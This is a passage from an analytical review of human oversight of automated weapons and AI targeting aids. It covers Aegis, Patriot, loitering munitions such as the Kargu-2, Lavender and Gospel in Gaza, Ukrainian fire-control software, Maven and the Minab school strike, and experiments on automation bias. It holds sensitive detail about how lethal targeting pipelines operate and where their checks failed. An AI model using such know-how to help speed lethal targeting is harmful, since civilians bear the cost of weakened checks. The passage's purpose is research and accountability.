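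Bode and Watts attribute the disaster to the complexities of human-machine interaction. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use it to illustrate algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias: the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is sound. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

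Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to Bode and Watts, it found that Aegis "performed as designed" but could not determine an aircraft's type, which required "human judgment". If so, Aegis never identified Flight 655 as civilian, and the crew had no such identification to reject.

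Aegis did provide accurate flight data. It correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the inquiry with the first public statement by Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor; Fogarty's inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. (One passage in Bode and Watts has Aegis correctly showing a descent, which contradicts both the inquiry and their own earlier account.) Kahn and colleagues are therefore right that the machine's data were better than the crew's conclusion. But misreading a display is different from rejecting advice, and more trust in algorithms would not necessarily have prevented the misreading.

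Later studies cited by Bode and Watts suggest how the misreading may have happened. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131, which the frigate *Sides* was using. The old number went to an American attack aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up 4474 would have found the attack aircraft, which was descending.

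The inquiry supports Bode and Watts's argument more than Kahn and colleagues', but does not fully prove it. It found that people had misread a working system under severe time pressure, with combat stress as a probable cause, and it recommended research on stress aboard ships with systems like Aegis. The argument that the display contributed to the error rests more on the later studies. The navy seems to have accepted some of that argument, because a seven-year research project led to changes in the Aegis displays.

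The *Sides* had no Aegis system but received the same radar data over a link, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. Correct judgement was therefore possible with that data. But the *Sides* was not one of the two ships reported to be fighting the gunboats, so comparing it with the ship that fired can't separate the effect of Aegis from the effects of combat or of a different captain.

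According to a covering memorandum published with Fogarty's report, the Secretary of Defense approved the findings, as modified by senior officers, and ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure. As with the Patriot crew, this leniency does not necessarily mean that superiors approved of the level of control.

### Twenty-four loitering munitions

Air defence systems mostly engage targets that approach the place they protect, whereas loitering munitions fly out to search for targets. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) uses similar public sources to catalogue 24 loitering munitions made by companies in ten countries. Eight of these are Israeli, and at least 16 states have acquired munitions on the list.

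Early loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy, which weighs about 130 kilograms, targeted enemy radars. Since the early 2010s, manufacturers have concentrated on smaller models, many of which a soldier can carry. Fourteen of the 24 models can carry fragmentation warheads for use against people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. Excluding those that target radars, the models can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have a range of 5 to 50 kilometres.

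A loitering munition with a range of 5 kilometres can reach an area of about 79 square kilometres, and one with a range of 50 kilometres can reach about 7,850. Bode and Watts argue that because the exact target is unknown at launch, a strike could fall anywhere within range, much as it could with an inaccurate explosive weapon. This is a serious problem if the munition chooses its own target. If an operator looks at the picture and approves the strike, the range does not measure how uncertain the operator is at that point.

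Companies advertise most of the munitions as needing that approval, and a majority reportedly let the operator call off an attack. But all 24 appear to have some automated navigation, and companies or analysts describe at least eight as having software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts infer a latent ability to find and strike targets without approval, but they inconsistently attribute it to "some" of the munitions, to "many", and to the munitions they examined in general. The strongest evidence for this ability comes from the eight with recognition software and from munitions that seek out radars, such as the Harpy.

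If a weapon can operate without a human in the loop, only a setting or an operating procedure may keep one there, as with Anduril's Altius drone. Jamming gives armed forces a reason to change that setting. In an article for the ICRC, Bode and Watts (2023) quote the chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". The executive has a commercial interest in making this claim, but the remark suggests that the company expects such a capability to attract buyers.

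### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that someone has used this ability concerns the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram Turkish quadcopter with a range of 10 kilometres and a flight time of 30 minutes. In a 2021 report, a UN panel of experts on Libya described an attack in March 2020 on retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. In one paragraph of the report, which is more than 500 pages long, the panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon system and wrote that such systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Newspapers around the world reported this as perhaps the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people.

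The manufacturer, STM, denied it, and its chief executive said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. STM had previously advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep-learning algorithms. After the UN report, it wrote in its brochures that an operator fully performs every strike and that the drone is autonomous only in navigation. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only its description of the drone.

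That is plausible, but it does not show which description was accurate. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate in 2018 and wanted to protect its reputation in 2021. The panel's wording is also ambiguous. A munition needs no data link if it searches for targets by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon, or if it simply flies to coordinates somebody has entered. STM's 2018 video also advertised the second mode as "fire-and-forget". The panel referred to a "fire, forget and find" capability, which suggests searching, but it did not specify which mode the drones were in or state outright that they had killed anyone. Mission logs or testimony from the operators might settle the question. Without them, the case is poor evidence that the Kargu-2 attacked on its own, although it is reasonable evidence that the drone was capable of doing so.

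### What this method can establish

Highley's objection about the missing successes also applies to these studies. The Patriot figures come closest to a failure rate. Two of the system's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, a rate the Army considered unacceptable. With so few cases, the data are compatible with an underlying rate from about 2 to 52 per cent, even if each engagement is treated as independent. To know how often crews misidentified friendly aircraft, a researcher would also need the number of friendly aircraft that crews tracked but did not engage.

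Records of success can be unreliable too. According to official figures for the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional investigation put the share it had brought down at under 9 per cent. One reason for the gap was that the official count included cases where a Patriot had only exploded close enough to a Scud. Adding the successes, as Highley wants, would help only if the counts were accurate.

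Manufacturers' brochures raise a different problem, because companies may emphasise autonomy to customers and play it down to the United Nations. The catalogues are therefore more useful for studying what companies think buyers and critics want to hear than for measuring what a weapon can do. STM's change of wording is good evidence that by 2021 it had become embarrassing to advertise an attack without human approval. This suggests that public debate can affect at least how companies describe their weapons, an influence that tends to be understated in the practice account.

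A system's design features also don't reliably show how crews use it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, depending on doctrine, training and certification. A catalogue that lists both systems under "can operate in automatic mode" does not show this difference.

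The two studies do establish that armed forces have fielded weapons with automatic modes since around 1980, in dozens of countries. The Patriot case also shows that a crew can have the formal power to stop an attack but lack the time or knowledge to use it well. This one case refutes the assumption that an operator's presence guarantees control, but it does not show that control is poor in other systems. Neither Phalanx nor Iron Dome shot down any of the five aircraft. Campaigners have cited these two systems as probably acceptable because they work within narrow limits and fire at munitions rather than people.

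More recent work has mostly used this evidence for new purposes. Bode's 2025 extension of the argument to decision-support systems relies on both catalogues, although a six-second response time has no obvious equivalent in an intelligence cell that works on a target for days. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy-type munitions as precedents. It argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and proposes certifying systems before the military awards a contract, so that commanders and Congress know where a system is likely to fail. The redesigned Aegis displays and the Patriot's new firing rule show that armed forces can still change a good deal after a weapon enters service, but both changes followed fatal mistakes. Patriot crews had also not been properly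 warned of weaknesses that the Army already knew about, so certification would help operators only if the results reached them.

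## Reports from recent wars: Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Outsiders rarely see targeting software in use, whereas companies advertise loitering munitions. Most public knowledge of AI decision-support systems in war comes from journalists' interviews with the people who use them and from armed forces' replies to those journalists. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed this material up to September 2024. They could not verify the accounts independently and treat them as signs of a trend rather than a definitive description of any system.

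### The programs reported in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used AI to find targets in Gaza well before the war that began in 2023. IDF officers called eleven days of fighting there in May 2021 "the first AI war". Ynet's *The first AI war?* has since considered the same label for the 2026 war with Iran. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, journalists described three programs. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Where's Daddy reportedly tracks people already on a target list and alerts an operator when one of them goes home.

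A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, gives the most detailed account of how Lavender and Gospel work. The reporters obtained documents and interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Their sources said that a person's Lavender score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed address and phone number. People fleeing bombardment also change both often. Gospel draws on hundreds of smaller algorithms. One image-recognition program searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

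Israeli commanders have made large claims about the speed of this software. In December 2022 Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, announced that the army was identifying as many targets in a month as it once had in a year. After retiring, he said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. The first claim implies a twelvefold increase and the second an increase of about 730-fold. Kochavi may have been describing different fronts or counting targets differently, but neither claim is much use as a measurement.

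On 2 November 2023 the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. It put the total number of targets in the first 35 days at 15,000, or about one every three minutes and twenty seconds. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the military turned to Gospel to refill its list of targets, which had run low.

### Twenty seconds and 37,000 names

The two best-known figures about Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Their testimony appeared in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, its Hebrew partner Local Call, and The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Four of the six said Lavender had at one stage linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to the two armed groups. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day,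 and adding nothing but "a stamp of approval".

Four witnesses therefore support the figure of 37,000, but the 20 seconds comes from one officer's description of their own work. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes a 20-second review as a procedure for a "time constrained target", which would make it more than a personal habit. But armed forces normally use that term for targets that may soon disappear, and it fits a man walking into a house better than a name that has been in a database for weeks. The Post's sources said that checking a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. These accounts could all be true if they describe different units, weeks or kinds of target. One of the Post's sources also confirmed Abraham's report that at certain times the only check required was that the target was male.

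Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, so the officers had a good reason to stay anonymous. Because they did, outsiders cannot check what posts they held or how much of the process they saw. Officers who approach a journalist may also be more troubled than their colleagues, although one of Abraham's sources defended using Lavender against junior militants and accepted its margin of error.

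The officers said that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate, a figure their unit got by checking a random sample of its output. This probably means that nine in ten of the people it marked belonged to one of the groups, so a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake. If Lavender had instead been wrong about one in ten of all residents of Gaza, which had about 2.3 million inhabitants, it would have marked more than 200,000 civilians. Officers told Abraham that the criteria kept changing, so a figure measured under one set of criteria may not hold after they are loosened.

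A shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the haste. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory". If 100 of them had worked twelve hours a day only on Lavender's list, they could have spent an hour on each of its 37,000 names in about a month. Commanders might not have waited that long, since one officer remembered hearing the demand "Bring us more targets" from superiors.

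### The Israeli military's account

In a statement last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to look into, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says that an analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after assessing the expected military advantage and civilian harm for that particular attack. Under the IDF's procedures, no one may treat a suggestion from Gospel, or a person's presence in Lavender, as sufficient grounds for an attack.

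Some of the IDF's account is compatible with the officers' testimony. The IDF denies that the systems select targets autonomously, but Abraham's sources did not claim that they did. They said that people approved the targets and that the approval was worth little. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. On its reading, which Nadibaidze and colleagues also cite, the army intended Lavender to store intelligence about persons of interest, but in practice soldiers may have used it to validate targets. The IDF's description of its rules could therefore be accurate even if units under pressure ignored them.

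Other contradictions are harder to explain. The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", whereas three of the Post's sources described a score that estimates this. The IDF also says it assesses civilian harm strike by strike, but two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, which is an allowance for a whole category of target.

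The IDF has an interest in the matter because South Africa has brought a genocide case against Israel before the International Court of Justice. Its emphasis has also changed. In November 2023 its press release advertised hundreds of attacks "carried out in an instant" with help from its AI target factory, but by June 2024 it was writing about analysts and procedures. The June 2024 statement gives no figure for how many suggestions analysts rejected, which would be the best evidence for its account. STM changed its description of the Kargu-2 in much the same way after the UN report on Libya.

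### Who set the bar

The Post's reporting suggests that the rules senior people set for using Lavender may have mattered more than the haste of individual officers, which is the focus of much of the commentary. Before the war, according to its sources, analysts needed at least two independent sources for each target. At the start of the war, commanders cut this to one piece of human-derived intelligence for people whom Lavender flagged, and some soldiers attacked without any. A Lavender user told the Post that cutting the work in half was "okay, because it's war", but that the problem was when "they sometimes cut all the work".

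In that remark, the speaker distinguishes a reduction that seemed proper in wartime from one that did not. Bode and Huelss's practice account needs this sort of evidence but rarely has it. A researcher who heard many analysts draw the same distinction would have found a norm.

Commanders also decided whom to look for. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of names depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". With a broad definition, the program flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Reviewers can catch the program's mistakes, but more time for each file would not have corrected this problem, because a careful reviewer applying the commanders' definition would have confirmed that the police officers matched it.

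The estimate of civilian harm had a similar flaw. A soldier told the Post that, for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts counted the people in a district by the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the screen showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. A district of 10,000 people with 2,000 phones still connected would score 20 per cent, but if half of those who stayed were children without phones, the true figure would be 40 per cent. A block in that district where every family had stayed would also show green, because the formula used a district average. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

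This reading is largely compatible with Abraham's reporting. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* cites the same kind of sources for its claim that officials loosened the criteria for killing people in their homes and accepted more civilian deaths. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also concludes that the military used the tools more for speed than for accuracy. Nobody can yet say how much of the harm came from the looser criteria and how much from haste, but review records could help to separate them. If analysts who took an hour rejected a far larger share of recommendations than those who took a minute, haste contributed substantially to the harm. If both groups rejected about the same share, the criteria probably caused more of it.

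In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) explains why the law should cover these earlier choices. Wolf divides the process into stages: deciding which class of people it is lawful to attack, deciding how to sort individuals into that class and by which features, and then sorting and locating an individual. Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers every stage. He uses Lavender as an illustration without assuming that the press described it correctly, so his legal argument holds even if journalists got some of the facts wrong.

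Senior officers may also have known little about what they were approving. One former official said reports to them did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could click through to the underlying data, but a commander who doesn't know that a program produced the assessment has no reason to ask for its error rate.

### Passing on targets in Ukraine

In most published accounts of the war in Ukraine, software serves a different purpose. It helps get the position of a target, such as a Russian howitzer, to someone who can hit it before it moves. Soldiers there generally already know that the howitzer is a lawful target.

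A volunteer group built Kropyva in 2014 to help with artillery calculations, and by one estimate 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it. A scout enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and Kropyva sends them to the nearest battery and calculates how to aim the gun. GIS Arta also shares enemy positions in real time, and reporters have compared both programs to Uber. Delta, which the defence ministry developed with NATO partners, gives commanders a live map of the battlefield for planning. Nadibaidze and colleagues are unsure whether Kropyva and GIS Arta use AI at all, and one expert calls such programs "traditional software".

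These programs pass on a judgement that someone has already made, whereas Lavender produces the suspicion itself. Ukraine's digital minister boasted in 2023 that information entering a system called Griselda reached soldiers in 28 seconds. That is close to the 20 seconds reported from Gaza, but it measures only delivery, and a scout may have watched the target for an hour beforehand. Fast delivery is still dangerous, because the gunner receives coordinates from a stranger and has to trust that the scout looked properly and that the dot on the map isn't a friendly unit or a farmhouse.

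The boundary between passing on targets and nominating them is not fixed. Griselda also processes material from satellites, social networks and hacked enemy databases, which brings it closer to finding targets. The American company Palantir supplies software that combines satellite images, heat sensors and drone footage, and its chief executive claimed it is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". The claim comes from the seller, and "responsible for" could mean anything from displaying a map to choosing what to hit. Even less is known about Russia's use of such systems. State media advertise Acacia-M, which is supposed to send commanders real-time data on enemy positions, while Russian military commentators debate whether their army can use such systems effectively.

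Ukraine therefore offers little evidence for or against rubber-stamping, but it shows that "decision support" covers very different tasks. Researchers studying control over Kropyva would look mainly at the scout, while those studying Lavender would look at the people who chose its criteria.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that computers could search drone video that analysts had been watching themselves. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir helps to build and which puts many kinds of data on one map. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. By early 2024, units such as the 18th Airborne Corps had been trying the system for years. That February, an official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped to find targets for more than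 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. She said people had checked its recommendations.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was on a much larger scale. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not measure how long a person spent on each target, because planners can prepare the opening strikes of a war months ahead and many officers can work in parallel. To work out the actual review time, a researcher would need the date on which someone approved each target and a record of what they looked at, and the Pentagon has published neither.

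### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 123 children, and counts of the total dead range from 150 to 175. President Trump publicly blamed Iran.

The United States has officially said very little about the strike. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

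Most of what is publicly known about the inquiry comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, too much reliance on AI, and staff cuts that had gutted an office that works to protect civilians. The article's headline is much stronger than this account, since AI is only one of several causes the officials named and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) repeats the Bloomberg findings for Russian-speaking readers in Ukraine. These articles all rely on Bloomberg's sources and should count as one piece of evidence.

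Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement and Bloomberg's could both be true. If an old file listed the building as a military site, a program that displayed the file correctly worked as designed. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, the deadliest known error of the war.

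David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very probably right, because a decision-support system by definition leaves the final decision to a person. But that doesn't show whether the person saw the date of the image or had any way of learning that the building was a school. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

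Armed forces made such mistakes long before they had this software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff picked the wrong building, and the databases meant to catch the error still listed the embassy at its old address. AI could have made matters worse at Minab in at least two ways. Its recommendation may have looked more current than the data behind it, or its speed may have persuaded someone that fewer analysts were needed. If the imagery was old and the protection office had lost its staff, a slower process might also have targeted the school. Only the inquiry's records could show which of these happened.

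Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The change suggests that commanders considered the earlier level of checking unacceptable, even if it had become normal. Like the Army after the Patriot accidents, Central Command changed the system around the operator. A second program may well catch an out-of-date image, but it will confirm the mistake if it draws on the same old database as the first.

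### Speed and precautions

Jessica Dorsey and the international lawyer Marta Bo think the duty of precaution is the legal duty most at risk. Their main case in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) is the reports from Gaza. They argue that once software helps to identify, select and nominate targets, it shapes decisions with legal consequences and may displace the people who are supposed to make them. They therefore reject the common view that such systems are harmless because they only advise. Speed, system errors and cognitive bias each weaken human oversight, and they are most worrying in combination.

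The argument depends on what an organisation does with the time it saves. Ten analysts who work eight hours a day and process ten targets can spend eight hours of work on each. If software finds 100 targets a day and the staff stays the same, each target gets 48 minutes. But an army could also keep to ten targets and use the time saved on searching to check who lives in each building. This is how the IDF's tools could make analysis more precise and less prone to error, as it says they do. Reports about the demand for targets in late 2023 suggest that commanders chose to process more targets instead.

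The time available also affects which checks are feasible. A headquarters planning to bomb a man's home can usually spend an hour on the decision, unlike an air defence crew, especially if software can alert it when he next goes there. A commander would have a weak case for calling a longer check infeasible if the only reason for hurry was the length of the target list.

Records showing that analysts spent as long on each target after the software was introduced, or kept rejecting bad recommendations at the same rate as the pace rose, would be evidence against Dorsey and Bo's argument. Fewer mistaken strikes than in similar operations by human analysts alone would be stronger evidence. Nobody has published such figures for any of these wars. The argument is therefore a well-founded warning about a risk that the Gaza testimony makes plausible but does not measure.

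### When every strike is lawful

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli scholars of international law, argue that AI can bring an army much closer to attacking every target the law allows, a problem that better checking would not solve. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) sets out their argument. Humanitarian law never requires an army to attack every lawful target. In past wars, armies left most lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and often because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day.

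The proportionality rule doesn't cap total civilian deaths, because it applies to each attack separately. If a commander may lawfully accept two civilian deaths to destroy a certain kind of depot, 100 such strikes may kill 200 civilians, and 1,000 may kill 2,000, without any single strike breaking the rule. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that strikes relying on decision support might need a stricter rule, such as a presumption of illegality above a fixed level of civilian harm, or a restriction to high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by hiding its forces among civilians even more.

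The best evidence for the argument is the Post's report that the Israeli target list had run low and that Gospel refilled it. If that is right, a shortage of targets would have slowed the bombing without the software. One of Abraham's sources said, "Because of the system, the targets never end." An Israeli colonel quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues said that the army could now assemble targets faster than it attacked them. This supports the argument only up to a point, because once an air force has more targets than it can bomb, the number of strikes depends on its aircraft, munitions and orders, and not on how many more targets the software adds.

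Shereshevsky, whose own experiment found no sign of automation bias, calls this a theoretical claim and acknowledges that it could be wrong, because an army without the software might cause just as much destruction in a bitter urban war. Russian forces wrecked Grozny in the winter of 1999–2000 without anything like Gospel, but they did so largely by shelling whole districts, whereas the argument is about armies that try to stay within the law and need a lawful target for each bomb. A closer test would be whether such an army stopped bombing when it ran out of targets and had no software to find more.

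The Gaza war may allow a comparison of this kind. For the first days, the IDF worked from a list that analysts had compiled over years, and then it turned to Gospel. A researcher who had the date, origin and outcome of each strike could compare the two periods. The comparison would be imperfect because commanders were loosening their rules on corroboration and civilian deaths in the same weeks, which would push the numbers in the same direction as the switch to Gospel.

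## Experiments on whether soldiers follow algorithmic advice

Journalists have reported how quickly officers in Gaza approved recommended targets, but they seldom know whether a particular recommendation was right. Experimenters write the advice themselves and deliberately make some of it wrong, so they know which recommendations should be rejected. They can also tell one group that the advice came from software and another that the same advice came from a person. But they have to leave out most of what surrounds a decision in war. Three teams have recently run such experiments on soldiers or officers in training, and none found the widespread rubber-stamping that critics of decision support expect.

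### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something or fails to act because the software raised no alert. If a program marks four army trucks in drone footage but misses the ambulance parked behind them, an analyst who looks only at the marked vehicles makes this error even though all four marks are correct.

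In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues collect several explanations for the bias. People tend to think of computers as objective and precise, and accepting a ready-made answer saves effort. Relying on a machine may also spare them guilt, because they can share the blame with it if the outcome is terrible, an effect psychologists call moral buffering.

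Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject sound advice from algorithms. People often lose trust in a program after seeing it fail, even if it is usually reliable, and they seem to become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

The same person can show both tendencies. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. An officer who approves everything follows all 10 wrong ones, and one who refuses everything rejects all 90 right ones. An officer who approves four in five without looking closely will follow about 8 wrong recommendations and reject about 18 right ones, and so makes both errors. Only an officer who can tell good advice from bad can reduce both errors at once. The approval rate alone doesn't show how many errors of each kind an officer made.

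An officer might show a good deal of both automation bias and aversion by accepting all of the software's advice about vehicles but none of it about people. Kahn and colleagues reason that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, which is true of someone who treats all advice alike but not of such an officer.

### Nine thousand civilians

The West Point study began as an experiment on the general public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024.

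Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In each round they gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then read advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether participants read that the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

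They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to recognise its limits. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. They tested this with an index that combined quiz answers (one fifth), familiarity with AI (two fifths) and experience of programming and AI applications (two fifths). The predicted probability that someone would change their answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent near the average respondent's score, and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

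The upper end of this curve is based on few respondents. Three quarters of all respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

A bigger problem is that people can change their answers for reasons other than automation bias. Half the advice was right, so many of those who took it were correcting their own mistakes. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when a coin toss would average 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training.

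An analysis in Horowitz and Kahn's appendix offers better evidence about judgement. It covers people who had done badly during practice, and includes only the changes to their answers that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as knowledge of AI increased. People who knew more about AI therefore seem to have been better at choosing which advice to take, as well as less willing to take it.

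Self-confidence also affected how often participants followed an algorithm's advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on its advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Participants changed their answers on a well-trained human analyst's advice about 24 per cent of the time, regardless of their practice scores. When the adviser was still in training, participants were more willing to follow an algorithm than a human.

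Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that low-ranking personnel do this sort of identification and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently than civilians would. They later tested that assumption with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 students from a compulsory course in international relations and offered a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The 236 who completed the survey took a median of 12 minutes. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier data who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

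Participants compared each aircraft with a guide to three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. In the first five of the ten trials, they could see enough to work out the answer. In the last five, the image could hide one feature completely, so they could not check the advice against it.

Each trial put the participant in one of nine conditions. Eight of these varied whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm, whether the adviser had finished testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

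Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors using only the easier trials in which the advice came from an algorithm. They counted it as automation bias when participants switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice, and as algorithm aversion when participants did not switch after right advice. In the table, the shares of trials with wrong and right advice are estimates that assume half the advice was wrong, as the random assignment implies. The other figures come from Kahn and colleagues.

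| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of wrong-advice trials (estimate) | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted probability from the statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change after right advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
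| As a share of right-advice trials (estimate) | 89% | 90% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier AI-advised trials, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The totals support this. Kahn and colleagues report 516 such trials, close to the roughly 524 expected if 236 cadets each do five easier trials and four of the nine conditions involve AI advice.

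The higher figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a model of 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. This is fewer than the roughly 1,050 trials expected, probably because some participants skipped questions. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. But the estimates in the table are almost the same without these adjustments, so the gap between the two sets of figures comes almost entirely from their different denominators. About 8 per cent is the better estimate of how often wrong advice misled a cadet.

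Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians on both measures. The model's margins of error do not overlap, running from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

### Why the aversion figures mislead

The aversion figures, nine in ten for both groups, almost certainly overstate how often participants rejected good advice. The measure records only whether a participant changed their answer, so someone who identified an aircraft correctly, read that the algorithm agreed, and kept the answer would count as averse.

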